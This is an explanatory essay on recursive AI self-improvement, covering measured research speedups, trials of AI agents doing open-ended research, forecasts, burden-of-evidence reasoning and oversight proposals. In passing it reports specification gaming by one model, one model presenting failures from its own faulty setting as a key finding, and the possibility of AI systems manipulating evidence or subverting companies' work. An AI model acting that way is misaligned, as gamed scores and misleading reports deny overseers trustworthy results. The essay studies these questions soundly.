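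Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at about twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A company could do so with a loop half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, so crossing the threshold is a good reason for concern about the pace of progress but doesn't establish that the progress is self-sustaining.

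In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson lists a one-time jump and tuning models to the tests as possible explanations for the doubling. If these explain much of it, *s* is smaller than METR's figures imply.

### Data that would narrow the range

AI companies already have, or could collect, most of what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask mainly for figures that they think companies could feasibly share:

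- The computing power used to train each model since 2024. Outsiders could then separate better algorithms from bigger training runs. Results at several sizes would also show how far the new algorithms depend on having more chips.
- Research spending, divided between staff, experiments, AI agents and data, and how fast each is growing. There are no public figures for the share that goes to agents. With these numbers, economists could calculate the return to research.
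- The productivity gain from a better model. A company could randomly give some teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research they complete. This would measure the gain per point directly, without asking people to guess.
- The share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well it does on real training problems.
- The value of extra chips compared with extra people. The best test would give teams random amounts of each, but that is expensive. A cheaper one is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

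Tadepalli would measure the speed of efficiency progress first, because knowing it would remove about 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. To judge the current loop, the trial of new models against old ones would be more useful, because Naam's estimate and the one by Cunningham and colleagues differ most on the gain per point. A company would have to repeat the trial with each new model, since a gain that was 3 per cent a point last year could be several times higher next year.

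## Whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do

An AI company could have models write all its code and run all its experiments and still have only weak recursion, if people still had to choose the questions, judge the results and drop failing lines of work. Strong recursion requires AI to do these jobs too. They take few hours compared with coding, but a mistake in one of them can waste the rest of a project.

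Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Most tests of AI research cover tasks that a computer can grade. Someone chooses the problem and the measure of success beforehand, and the agent tries to raise its score. These tests leave out most of what separates strong recursion from weak recursion.

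### Agents given unpublished research questions

In summer 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a method they call a shadow evaluation (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They gave an AI agent the main question from an unpublished paper, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

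They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was about an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credits each, further credits for chips, full web access, and six days.

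The authors rejected both results, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. The authors also found that the agents' first ideas resembled the approaches they themselves had tried early on.

Both agents stopped exploring early when their first ideas didn't work. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on artificially altered data, and never tried a new one. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that no method would succeed.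 Each agent used less than half of its model credits.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents couldn't tell which faults were fatal, so they added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

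Two papers are a very small sample, and the study had only five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely. Because the agents had to produce a paper, they may have written up negative results when a person would have said the project had failed.

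The team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether a different model and set of tools would do better. Sol found a more realistic dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one company's model or from badly chosen software.

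Before the runs, the team asked twelve of its collaborators, who study AI agents, what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't a surprise. But they underrated the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop they couldn't escape, and that didn't happen.

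Kirgis and colleagues had supplied the research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions, and two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed the five resulting papers. Their average scores were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. AI reviewers are a weak substitute for experts, but these reviews suggest that the agents picked safe questions and answered them competently.

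### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on more ordinary work, the kind its staff do every week. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it expects of employees, with 100 per cent meaning that it could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65 per cent each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

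An AI's lack of judgement can mislead researchers. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who accepted that finding might have spent months building on the result of a faulty setting.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached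 the level of a contractor.

Models may pass the easy items on the marking sheet first, so a score of 82 per cent doesn't mean that AI is 82 per cent of the way to replacing a researcher. Epoch also wrote the standard for its own jobs, and another organisation might care less about Epoch's style of chart. But the two leading models scored differently on these jobs even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a rising score on that index doesn't guarantee that research judgement is improving as quickly. This matters for METR's main public evidence of a speedup at Anthropic, which uses a version of the index.

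### Where AI has beaten researchers

Anthropic has reported more favourable results. In an experiment published in April 2026, it gave a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to learn the task well anyway. The measure of success is

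share of the gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 on a task and the strong model would score 80 with perfect labels. Two Anthropic researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered 23 per cent of the gap, which in this example is a score of 64.6. The agents recovered 97 per cent, or a score of 79.4, after more than 800 combined hours. That is roughly ten times as long as the two researchers worked, but the difference matters less than it would for a human team because a company can run many agents at once.

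People had chosen the problem and the measure, however, so the agents were not working on an open-ended question. Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* that a researcher also gave them an initial direction to explore. He adds that the work was fairly small in scale and that the method didn't carry over to a production model. Still, these agents had a score that went up when an idea worked, which the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked. An agent with a reliable score doesn't need much judgement to notice that it has reached a dead end.

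Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, by comparing models' research decisions with those people had made. Claude Mythos Preview's decision was better 64 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence that AI may already match people at some research decisions, although it comes from the company that makes the model.

But the percentage measures how often the model's choices were better, not by how much. Suppose each better choice saves a day and each worse one loses two. Over 100 decisions the model would save 64 days and lose 72, so the project would finish later than if people had made every decision. The agents in the shadow evaluations made many sensible small decisions, such as rerunning doubtful experiments, but failed mainly because they didn't make the large decision to start again.

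### Clark's case for full automation

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that AI may not need much originality to build its successor. He estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a leading model could train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, and a 30 per cent chance for 2027.

Much of his evidence is about engineering. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make the training of a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI did less well at the harder job of improving small models' benchmark results by fine-tuning them. The best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions that human researchers had trained.

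Clark then argues that AI development is mostly this kind of work. Researchers take a system that performs well, make it larger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. So AI that could do only the routine part could still improve itself, though more slowly than if it had new ideas. Genewein and colleagues found that efficiency gains came mostly from many small changes, which supports his argument.

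If Clark is right, self-improvement may not require the skill that the shadow evaluations tested. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility, and they don't know how much of the work at leading companies consists of open-ended questions like the two they used.

Their agents failed partly for lack of originality. They also stopped exploring too early, misjudged their budgets and kept working on projects that their own reviewers had rejected. An engineer scaling up a model needs to avoid all of these mistakes, which would cost far more in a large training run than in a $3,000 experiment. Clark expects the first self-trained successor to be a smaller model because leading models are expensive and depend on the hard work of many people.

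OpenAI's own assessments have moved closer to Clark's view since May. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "research intern" target. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI later classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. When OpenAI introduced this scale in 2025, it defined "High" as equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant would make research much faster, but people would still direct the work.

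### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly went from being weak to solving famous problems. Clark's essay shows how recently AI was weak at original mathematics. In its main example, a team tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting.

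By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. OpenAI's list of open problems that its model had solved was so impressive that Claude Fable, in an exchange quoted in *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, guessed it came from a fictional scenario about superhuman mathematics. These results came only months after the weak ones of the spring, which therefore did not show a lasting limit.

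The usual reply is that mathematical results are much easier to check than ideas for improving AI. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so developers can reward a model in training for each correct proof, and a model can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to include a success. An agent with 10,000 ideas for improving AI might also have ten good ones, but finding them could take thousands of experiments, and some of the results would be ambiguous.

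Mathematicians had also already posed the famous problems and agreed that they mattered. Solving some of them showed that AI could find answers people had failed to find, but not that it could decide which questions were worth asking. Patel's analogy is therefore strongest for parts of AI research with a clear target, such as making training faster, and weakest for choosing the direction of research.

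The difference may shrink if researchers find ways to grade open-ended work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes one attempt, in which Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol write follow-ups to scientists' papers, and the same scientists judge them without knowing which model wrote which. It suggests turning the weaknesses the scientists find into new items on an automatic marking sheet. If the sheet predicted experts' opinions well, a company could use it to train models' research judgement, much as it uses proofs to train their mathematical ability. However, models might learn to score well on the sheet without doing better research.

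### A fixed barrier or a moving one

If the missing skills were a fixed barrier, newer models should fail in the same way as older ones and by about as much. Some evidence supports this. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from different companies, made similar mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign the agents' software to prevent the failures seen in the pilot runs. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is close to the fault it was supposed to fix. In Epoch's test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher in November than GPT-6 Astra had in October.

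Other results suggest that AI is becoming able to do more of this work. Fable's score in Epoch's test rose from 65 per cent with version 5.1 to 82 per cent with version 5.2, though the scores are comparable only to the extent that the two rounds of testing were alike. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and staff there now partly automate that step.

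Models also differ in whether they follow up their own ideas. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Two other models considered starting the training on smaller images but never tried it, and made most of their gains by shortening the training schedule. Fable tried it and set a record. The idea wasn't new, but failing to pursue a promising idea was one of the main weaknesses in the shadow evaluations. The post also describes Fable as unusually prone to specification gaming, which means raising a score in ways that defeat the score's purpose, so people would still have to check its results.

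The barrier therefore seems to be moving, but how fast is very uncertain. The shadow evaluations used models that both companies have since replaced, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further runs with newer models and more papers. If the newer agents still abandon good questions after a few hours, Clark's date of 2028 will look too early. But the case for a lasting human role in research will be much weaker if authors begin to accept the agents' papers.

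Even people who think AI will overcome this barrier differ in their expectations. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job before the larger tests began. AI failed every task he set, and Hong and colleagues report that he expected this to change by the end of the decade. Clark thinks that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, this would reveal a fundamental deficiency in today's methods that people would have to invent something new to overcome.

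## How the burden of evidence should be assigned

Anyone can check Clark's forecast at the end of 2028, but companies and governments have to decide what to do before then, with incomplete evidence. "Burden of evidence" can mean who has to give reasons in a debate, how much evidence should change someone's mind, or how sure people should be before they act. These burdens can fall on different people, and much of the dispute over recursive self-improvement comes from treating them as the same.

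### Who has to argue

In a debate, whoever makes a claim has to support it. Bertrand Russell illustrated this in 1952 with a china teapot that orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope to see. People who doubt that the teapot exists don't have to disprove it. "AI will improve itself explosively" and "AI can't improve itself" are both claims that need support. Someone who says only "I'm not convinced" has nothing to prove, but also hasn't given anyone else a reason to reject the claim they doubt.

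In *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), Richard Whately proposed breaking ties by presuming in favour of existing arrangements, so that anyone who wants to change them must make the case. This doesn't help much here, because both sides can say they are defending the existing state of affairs. A sceptic can say that research has always run into diminishing returns, and an advocate can say that AI has kept improving, so a halt would be the change.

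We also can't use rules of debate to work out how likely a claim is. A jury should acquit someone it thinks is probably guilty if the prosecution hasn't proved the case beyond reasonable doubt, but the acquittal doesn't make the person innocent. It's fair for Felten to ask singularity theorists why the feedback would be strong enough, and for Yudkowsky to ask why research would suddenly get harder just as AI takes it over, but neither request is evidence about what AI will do.

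### How far evidence should move a belief

David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony should convince us of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Carl Sagan later popularised a shorter version, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Thorstad applies to the singularity. Bayes' rule makes the idea exact:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

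The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone starts at odds of 1:20, a probability of about 5 per cent, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become 1:2, a probability of 33 per cent. Someone who starts at 1:1 and sees the same evidence ends at 10:1, or 91 per cent. To become that confident, the first person would need evidence with a ratio of 200.

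Extraordinary evidence can therefore come from several findings that aren't dramatic on their own. Two findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each multiply the odds by 100, which takes the doubter from 1:20 to 5:1. But the findings have to be independent, so two newspaper reports of the same study count as one finding.

Evidence that both sides expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. Some of the evidence about AI research is of this kind, because advocates can call each bottleneck temporary and sceptics can call each advance unrepresentative. A January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by elsiejang1, concluded that it would be difficult to decide between the two views in advance using evidence.

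### Which precedents count

The starting odds that AI can recursively self-improve depend on which earlier cases we compare it with. Dean Ball describes two possible comparisons in Hyperdimensional. Nearly every technology has helped people make more or better versions of itself, but as far as anyone knows, none has planned and built its own successor.

An old formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much this choice matters. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* past cases, the formula puts the probability that it will happen in the next case at

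(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Suppose we list 19 major technologies, none of which designed its successor. The probability that the next one will is 1/21, or odds of 1:20. If someone objects that railways and steam engines are not evidence about AI because they could never do research, no relevant cases remain, and the probability is 1/2, or odds of 1:1. The doubter and the undecided person in the earlier example could therefore be looking at the same history but disagreeing about which cases are relevant.

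Neither figure is a serious estimate. The list of 19 is arbitrary, and with no relevant cases the formula gives even odds to any claim, including ones that contradict each other. But the example explains why people can disagree so much before they look at any measurements.

Humans may be the closest precedent, since they can do research. Ball points out that each generation adds to human knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children. A sceptic could count this as a failure of strong recursion. But the precedent is weak, because parents have never been able to edit a brain and test the result, whereas developers can change any parameter in an AI model and run it again the same day.

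### Starting odds for each claim

Almost every technology is a precedent for weak recursion, so the starting odds are high. To conclude that it is probably false, someone who starts at 20:1 in favour would need evidence more than 20 times as likely if it is false as if it is true. The evidence from AI companies supports it. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who denies that AI helps to improve AI, and nobody seems able to meet it.

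Strong recursion has no precedent, so anyone who predicts it by a particular date should supply the evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, says that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude does from beginning to end has risen to about a quarter, but according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude isn't yet fully autonomous in any area that the company measures.

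We should expect this rise if strong recursion is close, but we might also see it if AI is working through the easier tasks and will stall at the hard ones. It should therefore raise the odds of strong recursion by less than its size suggests. None of this supports the claim that strong recursion can never happen. A thousand technologies that didn't design their successors would make it less likely that the next one will, but wouldn't show that it is impossible.

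The precedents for self-sustaining acceleration are mixed. The chip industry needed more and more researchers to keep its pace, while human population growth sped up for thousands of years. METR's finding of a doubled pace is strong evidence against a very weak loop, but it can't show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Advocates who say it will sustain itself and sceptics who say it certainly won't both need better measurements.

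An intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense has no precedent, and there are strong physical reasons against it, so its supporters have by far the heaviest burden of evidence. The looser kind that Field and colleagues defined is more plausible. But it can't be more probable than strong recursion, because both require AI to do without people, and the looser explosion also requires sustained exponential growth.

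### What experts thought

Expert opinion is another possible source of starting odds. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively self-improve. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 had such doubts and still ranked the risk among the most serious.

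Interviewees at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues trace part of this difference to culture. One academic said that people in universities who raise the subject risk being seen as cranks, and another described scepticism as a habit of the profession. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of it and that they had watched many earlier objections prove false.

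Neither group is a neutral judge. Company researchers can see unreleased results, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have fewer commercial reasons to exaggerate but see less. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so they don't show how either group would interpret it.

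### Which forecasts have erred

The early forecasts were much too optimistic. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. For decades, anyone who simply expected such predictions to fail would have been right.

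More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published enough revisions to show how its views changed:

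| Date | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had |
| Early 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| Mid-2026 | Dates became slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 |

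The December revision is the most revealing. AI Futures Project explained in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it had moved the date back largely because it now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. METR later estimated this speedup at Anthropic, and its figure implies an acceleration about five months ahead of the original scenario. The dates were already moving closer again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little further change.

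The blogger Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one in 2026. Suppose a rival forecaster had given it 40 per cent. The acceleration would then have been ten times more likely on the rival's view than on Kokotajlo's, and we should shift our trust toward the rival in proportion. But this is one surprise, and a forecaster who often gives events a 4 per cent chance will sometimes see one happen.

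Lifland and Kokotajlo called METR's study the biggest single influence on their November revision, so the revised forecast adds little independent support to the study. If Ord is right that Anthropic's overall pace has risen by a factor of only 1.4, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt's forecast would then be at the edge of its range instead of far too low.

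Zvi objects instead that no one should have needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress. He argues that forecasters who expect the next report to shorten their timelines should shorten them now. He also worries that some people are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly less than half.

The record therefore doesn't justify always doubting fast progress or always expecting it. Bold predictions failed for decades, but predictions of modest speedups also failed in 2026. All of these errors were about timing and pace, so they aren't evidence of whether strong recursion is possible.

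### How sure to be before acting

People often have to act on possibilities they think are unlikely. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence we need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose that failing to act on a real danger costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Without action, the expected cost is 9 × *p*. With action, it is 1 × (1 − *p*), because the action turns out to be unnecessary if the danger isn't real. Acting is better when

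9*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 10 per cent.

Other ratios give other thresholds:

| Cost of missing a real danger, compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Criminal courts have the opposite priority. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 per cent.

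With a threshold of 10 per cent, the doubter who started at 1:20 shouldn't act at first. After seeing the tenfold evidence, the doubter still gives the claim only a 33 per cent chance of being true, but should now act, as should the person at 91 per cent. They can agree on what to do while continuing to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement will take off.

How likely a runaway loop must be to justify a precaution depends on the burden that precaution imposes. Requiring companies to report how much research AI does for them imposes little burden, so even a small chance of a runaway loop could justify it. Halting AI development everywhere would impose a far greater burden and would need a much higher probability.

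The threshold also depends on how well the action works. If it prevents only a third of the damage, the ratio in the example falls from nine to three and the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent.

### The costs of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle can't guide policy, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Ball makes a similar argument against a ban on using AI to improve AI. Companies use AI to monitor their AI agents, strengthen their security and study how models work, so a ban could make AI less safe. It could also delay new medicines and materials. Ball favours keeping people in control of AI development but doesn't think weak recursion is risky enough to justify a ban.

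Restricting development also carries a competitive risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. President Trump has likewise warned that strict rules could help China catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers that tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China would preserve the American lead and give companies time to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

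These objections justify requiring more evidence for particular measures, sometimes much more, but not certainty. Waiting also has drawbacks, and elsiejang1 warns that conclusive evidence may arrive only after it is too late to prepare.

Comparing the harm of a missed danger with the harm of a false alarm can justify only so much precaution. If someone claims that missing the danger would be a million times worse, a one-in-a-million chance of it is enough to justify acting. But a critic can then propose an equally remote disaster that the precaution might cause, and the calculation no longer favours either side. The method is useful only when the probabilities come from evidence and both kinds of harm are reasonably well understood.

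### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic used to put the burden of proof on itself. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached certain capabilities unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and one executive said unilateral promises made no sense while competitors raced ahead.

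Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research, developers should have to make "a strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe. Ideally, outside bodies would judge whether the argument was good enough. AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence, so Anthropic adds that reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated it. But Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to following these recommendations.

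Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the other, all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is faster, the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
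- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

The words "expect" and "plausible" make this threshold easier to meet than a demand for proof. That suits an early warning, because benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them, but it also leaves a lot to Anthropic's judgement. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees described the dilemma that the more precisely people define a red line, the less closely it matches the danger they are worried about.

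*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents Anthropic filed for its planned share sale and shows how quickly the company's position changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

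A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about the company's expected progress. But the filing doesn't name the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, which makes the filing more credible than an advertisement. They also have an incentive to warn about every possible risk, so outsiders shouldn't treat the filing's statement as a measurement.

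### When the argument fails but the conclusion survives

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey itself had weaknesses, and Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report.

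METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so since its release. Anthropic had failed to meet its burden of proof, but other evidence supported its claim.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. When Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold, the reason was faster progress, not a model that could replace its researchers.

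METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly divided verdict. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

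### When companies hold the evidence

Courts sometimes require the party that holds the relevant facts to produce them, because asking anyone else would be unfair. A similar argument supports putting more of the burden on AI companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting, from AI developers or the main hardware suppliers, on how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

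METR could reasonably treat the lack of public reports about Opus 4.6 as evidence because many people had been using the model for months. The same reasoning fails for a model that only a company's staff can use, since outsiders would hear nothing either way. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected companies to release them.

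Redactions are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic did not want to help its competitors, which would have been a reason to withhold METR's evidence whether it was alarming or reassuring. We can therefore infer little about that evidence from the redactions alone.

Companies could share the evidence confidentially instead of publishing it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with how companies divide their computing power, how much of their research spending goes to equipment instead of people, how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems try to subvert the companies' work. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and other research. If safety research is harder to automate,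 it will fall further behind as self-improvement speeds up.

Amodei and Ball disagree about how worrying recursive self-improvement is, but both want outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would give evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, make testing compulsory, and allow the authorities to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without comparable progress on safety. Sarma and colleagues look for policies that would work well across many plausible rates of progress. Reporting and outside access qualify because they would be useful whether the self-improvement loop turned out to be weak or strong.

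Amodei also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a more capable new model to improve later ones. This would put the burden of evidence on the developer before each round of self-improvement. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and has delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a new generation normally took six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add a third to a half to that time, and a 14-day wait would add about 8 per cent. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.
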